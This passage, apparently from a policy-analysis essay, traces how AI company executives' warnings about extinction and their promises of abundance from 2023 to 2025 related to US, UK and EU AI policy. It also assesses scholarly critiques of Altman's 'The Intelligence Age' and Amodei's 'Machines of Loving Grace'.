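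Leach's best example of inevitability is Blumenthal's remark in July that a pause in AI development was not "going to happen". She concludes that this belief kept Blumenthal from considering rules that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. But six weeks later he proposed licensing the companies. He seems to have ruled out a pause but not regulation, which was also OpenAI's position.

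### The White House's list of promises

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behavior (known as red-teaming), to protect their models' weights, or trained parameters, to label AI-generated images and audio, and to prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

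Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and any others already released. Most of the promises about testing and security therefore did not apply to anything the companies were selling. OpenAI's founders had proposed a similar exemption in May. The commitments do not include the stricter ideas OpenAI had suggested, such as outside review before training and a limit on the growth of capabilities.

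In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies also did not say how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or when they would let the public download one. The researchers suggest that some of the security promises responded to the government's own worries. The head of the National Security Agency and the US ambassador for cyberspace had warned that rivals such as China might steal leading models, and two senators had proposed legislation on whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

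The administration and the companies did not publish their drafts, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote which promise, but they can trace one distinctive item. Altman had told the Senate that a regulator should block models that could "self-replicate". In July the companies promised to test whether models could copy themselves or "self-replicate", in a list that also covered weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and bias. The G7 countries used nearly the same list in a code of conduct for AI developers that October, and European lawmakers used it again in Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act.

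So many items match that the recital clearly drew on OpenAI's warnings, but this does not mean the concern originated with OpenAI. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself before OpenAI released the model. The recital creates no duty by itself, but it guides how officials interpret the duties elsewhere in the Act.

### Executive Order 14110

The administration was already developing an executive order when it announced the commitments, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Biden signed the order on October 30. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), including how they protected its weights and what red-teaming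 had found. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

OpenAI had said in February that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs, and this rule gave the US government some. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had offered the same threshold, 10^26 operations, as an example of how to identify models that might be dangerous. The group included academics, think-tank researchers and employees of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The match would normally suggest that officials took the number from the paper, but they could have arrived at it themselves, because 10^26 is also the first power of ten above the computation used to train the largest models of the time.

 

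The reporting rule was binding, which makes it the strongest candidate for an effect of the companies' warnings in Washington that year. But that would require evidence that Biden would not have issued the rule without the warnings, and accounts from people involved suggest several influences on him. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and had heard about voice cloning. Reed and Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it added to the president's worries.

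Large parts of the order had little to do with the warnings. Biden told the housing and labor departments to issue guidance on discrimination in tenant screening and in hiring by federal contractors. His administration had raised similar concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months.

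### The extinction statement in London and Brussels

Two European leaders quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read it in a speech on October 26, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Both attributed it to experts, and neither pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

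Sunak met those three executives in Downing Street on May 24, and his office said the risks they discussed included existential threats. He announced the summit two weeks later. Because of this timing, and because governments do not routinely hold such summits, the summit is a more plausible result of the companies' warnings than anything that happened in Washington. But Sunak had already set aside £100 million for a task force on advanced models in April, and the government has not published the papers that would show why he decided on a summit.

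At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not use the word "extinction", and it also called for attention to fairness, bias and privacy. Britain turned its task force into an AI Safety Institute, and several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models. In the speech where he quoted the extinction statement, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

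Von der Leyen drew a different conclusion from the same sentence. She called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world, asked lawmakers to adopt it as soon as possible, and proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits. The two leaders used the sentence to support opposite policies on legislation, which suggests that it did little to determine which policy they chose.

### What OpenAI asked for in private

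The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and impose heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for thousands of purposes. During 2022, European governments and members of parliament discussed whether to treat these models as high-risk by default.

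In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper, which Billy Perrigo of *Time* obtained through freedom of information requests and reported on in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for a human's work, and preferred a requirement to tell people they were dealing with AI.

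The final Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, matches both requests. It does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and it requires providers to disclose or label AI-generated content rather than classifying the systems that produce it as high-risk. But it also gave OpenAI obligations that were not in the 2021 proposal. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes "systemic risk" if training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure its systems. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that line. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

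The result is close enough to OpenAI's request to count as uptake, and the company's lobbying may well have had some effect, but the documents don't show how the law would have looked without it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and a law organized around uses was always going to be hard to apply to a model that has no particular use.

The story was news because it contrasted with OpenAI's public position. On May 24, the day he discussed existential threats with Sunak, Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. A week earlier, he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He withdrew the London remark two days after making it. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted strict rules only for future systems, as it had proposed in May, but rules for systems that do not exist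 yet place very little burden on a company.

### How companies reach policymakers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how the industry influences American AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and a few people from Europe. They did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

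| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise and prominent executives | 7 |
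| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

The interviewees had the table in front of them, so the counts partly reflect what the researchers thought to list. The counts also measure how many experts noticed a channel, not how much it changed policy. Lobbying is better documented. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them.

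In the interviews, experts described executives setting the agenda by telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, that safety conflicted with innovation, and that open-source models were too valuable to the economy to restrict. The companies were using versions of the race and abundance narratives against regulation. Some interviewees also worried about self-regulation. One said that announcements like the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for the rules that follow.

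Most of the interviewees did not believe companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues do not count influence alone as capture. Most interviewees feared companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, a suspicion many commentators had raised after Altman asked for licenses. By contrast, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

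Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They base this on press reports, including Perrigo's for *Time*, so their claim should not count as independent confirmation of his story about OpenAI.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Congress voted on so few AI bills that legislators' votes are little evidence of whether the warnings changed their minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. They surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and asked another 504 the same questions a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, whose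 support was already high. The share who expected AI to have a negative overall impact by 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent.

Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and newspapers reported on the releases and the call. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, so some officials answered around the time of Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" influences besides ChatGPT. A survey in January 2023 would have helped a lot, because officials could have tried ChatGPT by then but would not yet have heard that spring's warnings. Comparing answers from just before and just after May 30 might still reveal something about the extinction statement's effect, but probably not much with only 504 people.

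Across both surveys, 83 percent of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, with 80 percent in favor. If talk of extinction had reached these officials, they were still concerned about more ordinary harms. But they do not write federal law, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

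### Did talk of extinction displace other rules?

Several critics say that the warnings did push concerns about present harms out of policy debates. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his account, AI executives instead directed attention to future catastrophes just as politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act. He says this made present harms look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control the technology.

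He supports this by arguing that governments used to mean proven harms when they wrote about AI risks in official documents. He cites American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021, which he says never mention societal collapse. This is not quite right, because the Obama White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described superintelligent machines that might leave humanity extinct, although it concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. His broader point about attention still holds, since seven years later two heads of government or their equivalents were reading the extinction statement aloud.

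His account of what followed is weaker. He writes that von der Leyen quoted the statement, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and a few months after that pushed to water down much of the AI Act. In the speech, she presented voluntary commitments as a way for companies to apply the Act's principles before it came into force. The Commission did not propose simplifying and delaying parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

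Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar argument in an academic journal. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, a useful finding about the papers themselves. As evidence that the narrative is "materializing in policy decisions", they cite von der Leyen's speech and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to help lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. These are good examples of policymakers taking up the narrative and giving its proponents access, but neither shows that anyone dropped a rule on present harms.

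In another AlgorithmWatch publication, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain how displacement could work. If a policymaker multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They add that this reasoning attracts funding, citing $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also report that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. They take long-term risks seriously and object mainly to ranking them above everything else. But their evidence concerns a foundation more than the companies, and they do not show that any legislator made this calculation.

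The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that good governance has to deal with immediate and long-term risks together. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had called talk of AI doomsday a distraction. His principle is sound, but it is about what policymakers ought to do. They have limited time, as he acknowledges, so they might still have neglected one risk for the other.

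The AI Act is the best test of whether the warnings displaced work on present harms, because it was the main binding law on those harms. The European Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, and lengthened the Commission's list of forbidden uses. The final Act bans social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also imposes duties on AI used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Lawmakers kept these provisions when they added the rules on systemic risk.

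National governments did weaken some protections during the negotiations. They won exceptions for the police, for example, but they justified these by citing security, not the risk of extinction. The hardest fight of late 2023 was over the most capable models, when France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead of binding rules. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. In this fight, the pressure to weaken the law came from people who wanted Europe to have its own major AI companies, which gave them a strong reason to play down catastrophic risk.

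In the United States, Congress passed no comprehensive law on present harms in 2023. If concern about extinction had displaced concern about those harms, one would expect a law on extinction, but Congress passed none. Blumenthal reminded his colleagues in May that they had also failed to act on social media, and that failure came long before anyone in the Senate talked about superintelligence. The states did enact 14 AI laws that year, according to Hatz and colleagues, on matters such as profiling, police use of AI and deepfakes in political advertising.

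The British government decided against new AI legislation in a white paper of March 2023, two months before Sunak met the three chief executives. This weakens what might seem the critics' strongest case, that Britain held a summit on extreme risks but passed no new law on ordinary ones. The warnings may have helped Sunak look active without legislating, and they certainly shaped what the delegates at Bletchley discussed over two days. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether extinction headlines make ordinary readers care less about present harms.

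## 2024: the essays on abundance

In the autumn of 2024, sixteen months after signing the statement on extinction, Altman and Amodei each published an essay about how well AI could turn out. Altman posted "The Intelligence Age", about a thousand words long, on his website on September 23. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published the following month, gave a far more detailed version of the abundance narrative, with estimates for cancer, lifespans and economic growth. Amodei wrote that he focuses on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future.

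### Altman's thousand words

Altman wrote that within a couple of decades people would do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents", and that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". He expected triumphs such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics to eventually become commonplace.

Altman put a date only on superintelligence, which he thought possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though he added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported this as a sign that AI could overtake humans sooner than many people expect. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, showed how vague the prediction is. Three thousand days would end in December 2032, but anything under ten thousand could arguably count as a few thousand, which would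 stretch the prediction to early 2052. Altman also did not define superintelligence.

Altman's confidence came from deep learning, which he said had worked and "got predictably better with scale" as people put more resources into it. He concluded that "we will solve the remaining problems". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that many technical experts disagreed and thought AI would need methods beyond OpenAI's. Models had been improving with size for years, which supported Altman's view of scaling, but he had no similar record to show that better models would lead to universal prosperity, and he wrote little about how that would happen.

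Altman did stress that abundance would depend on infrastructure. Without enough chips and energy, he wrote, AI would be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". In 2021 he had wanted to tax companies and land so that most people would not end up worse off, but now his answer to inequality was more computing power, which OpenAI also needed for its business. He had also become calmer about jobs. In 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero, but in 2024 he wrote that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think".

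Siegler suspected that Altman was appealing to governments for power and other resources, since the United Nations General Assembly was opening its annual debate. Axios suggested he was addressing investors, because OpenAI was reportedly about to raise some $6 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion. Both explanations are based on the essay's timing, and Altman may have had both audiences in mind. On the day he posted the essay, he told Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration". Nine months later he described it as "well within grasp".

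Early readers mostly argued about his tone. McKay writes in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called the essay a victory lap and wondered whether it was premature, and that TechCrunch called it speculative. McKay preferred the word "conviction".

### Amodei's estimates

Amodei described a world in which "everything goes right". He thought that powerful AI, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after it arrives, so a delay would postpone them without proving them wrong. Part of what he described came quickly, with AI doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products by January 2026, according to Axios.

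To estimate how much such a system could achieve, Amodei used an idea from economics and asked how much extra intelligence would help when something else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He listed five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He therefore rejected both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that these limits would leave it with little to add.

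His argument about biology, the most developed part of the essay, goes roughly like this:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.
2. A shortage of talent limits how fast these discoveries come. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
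3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams can work at once.
4. Millions of AI biologists, designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them, could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would squeeze 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

Amodei's claim about talent is the weak point in his argument, because he looks only at discoveries that worked. In hindsight, CRISPR needed only somebody clever enough to develop it, but in the 1980s it was one of many curiosities, most of which led to nothing. More researchers would have pursued more of those dead ends as well. His argument also depends on new treatments reaching patients quickly. He allows about a year to test and approve a drug that works very well, citing the nine months that regulators took to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19.

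If progress is as fast as he predicts, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. He bases the last figure on the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled from about 40 to 75, so another century's worth of progress might double it again. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which can raise the average without anyone living past 110. Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent are better evidence, though that increase is still well short of a doubling.

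Amodei is less sure about poverty. He hopes for economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's income per person at about $2,000, which would grow at that rate to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so his claim is roughly right for ten years, provided the population does not grow. He calls this growth "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

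He makes no such forecast about politics, where he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", and he worries that AI will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He notes that a forthcoming paper from the research organization RAND lays out much the same strategy. The United States had also been restricting chip exports to China since October 2022. A later law that follows this strategy will therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that his essay influenced it.

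He is vaguest about work. He writes that in the long run AI will be so cheap and capable that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he thinks a basic income would be only a small part of a solution and that every option has serious problems.

### Barkett's four operations, checked against the essays

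Barkett argues that the same four rhetorical operations underlie both essays, though they differ in length and tone. Because OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reasons to sound different, he suspects that their position at the frontier, as well as their leaders' personalities and publicity plans, draws them toward the same story.

Barkett argues that Amodei and Altman both deny being prophets and then prophesy. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett has a point, since by the end Amodei expects many people to be "literally moved to tears" and calls his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". But Amodei was objecting to leaders who think it is their mission to bring about the future single-handedly, and he does not claim that mission for himself. For Altman, Barkett relies on the sentence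 "It will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk and has nothing to do with prophecy. He could have cited Altman's remark that "no one can do it justice by trying to write about it now", which comes just before Altman lists the triumphs ahead.

Barkett has stronger evidence that the essays present AI's arrival as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett notes that a path has a destination before anyone sets out on it. He is less convincing when he says that Altman's three-word summary, "deep learning worked", hides the choices and investments behind the technology, because Altman's longer summary in the next sentence adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

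In Amodei's case, this operation concerns politics. Amodei writes that democracy and the rule of law are "where humanity was already headed" and that AI could get us there faster. He also imagines an "eternal 1991", recalling the end of the Cold War. Barkett takes this to mean that AI will make liberal democracy's victory permanent. The word "eternal" supports that reading, but Amodei defines the phrase as a world where democracies have the upper hand, and says only that his coalition strategy "could optimistically lead to" it. A little earlier, he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett's best evidence is a sentence he doesn't quote, where Amodei says the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem "inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)".

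Barkett also finds that Altman and Amodei both concede risks without changing their conclusions. This is a fair description of Altman, who raises the disruption of work and immediately adds, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He then says that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Barkett treats Amodei's five limits as a way to make guesses look like calculations. The tenfold speedup is a guess, as Amodei says himself.

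But the limits do change Amodei's conclusions. Because of them, he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, and he expects only about half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. These concessions therefore pass Barkett's own test, which is whether a concession narrows the claims that follow. Barkett also quotes Amodei as writing "maybe 1000x", a phrase that does not appear in the essay on Amodei's website. Amodei wrote that he was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be a speedup of 100 to 200 times. Barkett would have had a better case if he had pointed out that Amodei uses a parenthesis to set aside misaligned AI, the danger that could overturn the whole vision.

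Implied indispensability is the hardest of the four to check, because Barkett finds it partly in what the essays leave out. He says neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and both use a "we" that could mean humanity or the company, as in Altman's "we need to drive down the cost of compute". Amodei ends with the hope that "we" can "play some small role in making it real", but Barkett thinks the scale of the preceding predictions cancels the modesty.

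Barkett is wrong about some of the omissions. He counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are four, including one in the acknowledgments. More importantly, Amodei's main evidence that AI can transform biology is AlphaFold, a system from his competitor Google DeepMind. He also thanks the winners of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, who included AlphaFold's creators, "for showing us all the way". That is an odd choice for someone trying to make Anthropic look indispensable. A critic could also have read constant praise of Anthropic as a claim to indispensability, so it is hard to see how a chief executive could pass this test. One omission does support Barkett, though, since neither author mentions SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of frontier models that the state's governor vetoed in the weeks between the two essays.

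Barkett's larger claim is that the companies' position explains the resemblance. Supporting it would require a comparison with people in other positions, but he has only two texts, both by heads of frontier labs. He limits the claim to firms that work at the frontier, emphasize safety, address policymakers and say that civilization is at stake, and he says no other firm fits this description. That leaves no other firm that could be a counterexample, which makes the claim very hard to test.

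### Fourteen texts, scored

Pérez-Urbina used a wider sample, with two texts each by seven people: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to 2025. The Techno-Supremacy Doctrine he describes has four parts: framing social problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, assuming that technology is better than other approaches, and having an almost religious faith in its power. He uses three codes for each part, and ten more for how an author responds to concerns about AI. A sentence can have several codes. His invented example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", counts both as a promise of utopia and as a claim that technology drives progress.

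These are some of the codes, with the points he gives them:

| | Two points | One point |
|---|---|---|
| For the doctrine | Promising a utopian future; calling technology the driver of progress; answering a concern with a technical solution; dismissing or minimizing a concern | Putting efficiency first; rushing to implement a solution; refuting a concern; mentioning a concern that other people have raised |
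| Against the doctrine | Denying that technology is the driver of progress; answering a concern with a law or another non-technical solution | Denying that efficiency comes first; admitting a risk |

A text's adherence is its points for the doctrine minus its points against, per thousand words, so the double weights affect the results. Suppose a chief executive admits that AI systems might deceive their users, then promises research on detecting deception. The admission scores one point against the doctrine and the promise scores two points for it, so he looks more devoted to technology than if he had written neither sentence. If he had asked for a law instead of promising research, the two sentences would have scored three points against. Counting technical fixes as support for the doctrine makes sense for a problem such as unequal schooling, where they may distract from the causes. But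 some dangers of AI need technical work, and a plan to do that work is scored the same way.

On average, the authors leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but they varied widely. Pérez-Urbina scored "The Intelligence Age" as strongly in favor and one-sided, and placed both of Andreessen's texts at the same extreme. His clearest example of the opposite was also by a chief executive, Amodei, whose speech at the 2023 Bletchley summit was about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for increasingly capable models.

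Pérez-Urbina uses "The Intelligence Age" as his example of the ten texts that pair utopia with technological progress. He and Barkett both analyze the sentence in which Altman writes that, after thousands of years of progress, "we have figured out how to melt sand" and make it into chips that run AI. Pérez-Urbina says that Altman explicitly gives humanity the credit, while Barkett says that the vague "we" conceals the investments and decisions of particular institutions. They still agree that the sentence makes AI look like the natural result of all human history, so that impression probably depends more on the span of history the sentence covers than on the word "we".

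In 13 of the texts, the author admits a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favors technology. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admits no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern especially insidious when an author turns straight from a risk to a technical fix, because repetition makes that response seem like common sense. However, people who raise a problem in public usually go on to say what they would do about it, and the 13 texts include Amodei's speech about safety rules, so readers can't use this pattern to tell a serious warning from a token one.

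Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai went from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly in favor in 2025, and Khosla from neutral in 2017 to strongly in favor in 2024. But two texts per person are too few to show a trend. Pérez-Urbina preferred to pick two different kinds of text by each author, so a difference in scores could reflect the genre rather than a change of mind. Altman's two texts, an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* and "The Intelligence Age", appeared only two months apart. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may come from the audience and the occasion.

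Barkett puts *Machines of Loving Grace* and an article by Suleyman in a separate category, which he calls Benign Techno-Optimism. In his view, Amodei promises a near-utopia but tempers this by denying that technology makes progress inevitable and by proposing nontechnical solutions. Barkett sees the same structure in Altman's essay.

Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree because they treat Amodei's concessions differently. Pérez-Urbina credits each concession where it occurs, so Amodei's doubts about democracy offset some of his hopes for biology. Barkett concludes that the optimism has overridden the concessions by the end of the essay. On democracy, the essay supports Pérez-Urbina, because Amodei never withdraws his doubt. No single passage can settle the disagreement about the essay as a whole, because someone has to judge how many concessions make an optimist moderate. Pérez-Urbina largely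 made that judgment when he set his weights, while Barkett made it as he read. Because the weights are published, another researcher can change them and see whether Amodei is still classified as benign. Having a second person code the texts would also help, because the scores depend on how Pérez-Urbina understood each sentence.

They may differ less than they seem to. Pérez-Urbina wonders whether benign optimism is just a more sophisticated way to keep the industry in charge of its own oversight, a question that counting sentences cannot answer.

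### A safety institute, an investor and critics of the industry

For their comparison, Oldenburg and Papyshev went outside the frontier labs. They chose a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligence is likely to wipe out humanity. They set it beside "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, published in October 2023. The last text was the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which criticizes the industry for the harm it does to marginalized people. They compared the three on four dimensions:

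| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments step in | Endless growth and an end to scarcity | Technology that serves marginalized communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival; in the end everybody loses | Markets and ambition; entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Care and shared authority, with pay for people who take part in research |
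| Role of science and technology | AI takes over science and moves beyond human understanding | Technology can solve every material problem | Technology is political and sometimes isn't the answer |
| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe is almost certain without an international "off switch" | Free markets bring prosperity if governments stay out of the way | Inequality deepens unless communities resist |

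Andreessen wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth". He called the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good reason to think it safe, an enemy. Axios found his manifesto similar to Altman's "The Intelligence Age" because both men expected prosperity to eliminate social and political problems. It traced their vision to science fiction, including Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which depict a society without material want. A few weeks later Amodei ended his essay by discussing one of those novels, and admitted that he was breaking his own rule against science fiction.

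Altman and Amodei still differed from Andreessen in what they wanted from governments. Andreessen mostly wanted governments not to interfere. Altman wanted more infrastructure, which Siegler took as a request for government help. Amodei wanted governments to restrict chip supplies, support global health and make sure new treatments reach everyone.

MIRI agrees with both men that AI could far exceed human abilities and change nearly everything. It disagrees with Amodei about whether anyone can prevent this. Amodei calls the technology's basic development inevitable, while MIRI, which is convinced that disaster is coming, wants governments to be able to halt that development.

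Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR are all determinists, because each describes a future that will arrive unless people do what it recommends. That definition is too broad, because it covers almost anyone who calls for action, including a doctor who says an infection will kill the patient without treatment. The label fits Andreessen better, since he dismisses every route to prosperity except technology and free markets.

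Using a single text for each camp also affects the comparison. Oldenburg and Papyshev used an individual to represent the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, because that camp has fewer formal organizations. DAIR's text is about how to do research, so readers would not expect it to contain forecasts like MIRI's.

Amodei assumes that refusing AI is a mistake. He worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse the benefits of AI and fall further behind, and he compares them to opponents of vaccines. He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them and hopes that better scientific understanding will change their minds. DAIR instead treats refusal as a legitimate decision about what a community wants. Barkett similarly criticizes both essays for presenting people in poor countries as beneficiaries of AI who have no part in deciding what it should be for. Amodei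 does say that respecting poor countries' self-determination matters, but he raises it while asking how to get their governments to adopt AI economic planners.

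## 2025: inevitability and the race with China

In their 2024 essays, Altman and Amodei mainly promised abundance. In 2025 the AI companies still promised prosperity, but their main argument to governments was now that China would win the race unless the companies got help.

### From Stargate to Paris

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank. Stargate was a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centers over four years. Trump said he wanted to keep the technology in the country and named China as a competitor. Son said AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow.

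Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that such promises motivated Stargate and also help motivate limits on AI regulation. Son's remarks show that he sold the project partly on AGI. But OpenAI also wanted data centers because it was short of computing power for its existing products.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's best models did, and anybody could download it. American executives who warned about China could now cite a specific product.

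In February, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he cautioned against "excessive regulation", as Fox Business reported a month later in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. He also said that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether it would benefit the public or the company. Many people had said the same about Altman's 2023 request for licenses, and a company that repeated the request in 2025 could expect the White House to be suspicious.

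The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks. But when his company and OpenAI wrote to the White House the next month, both put American leadership first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

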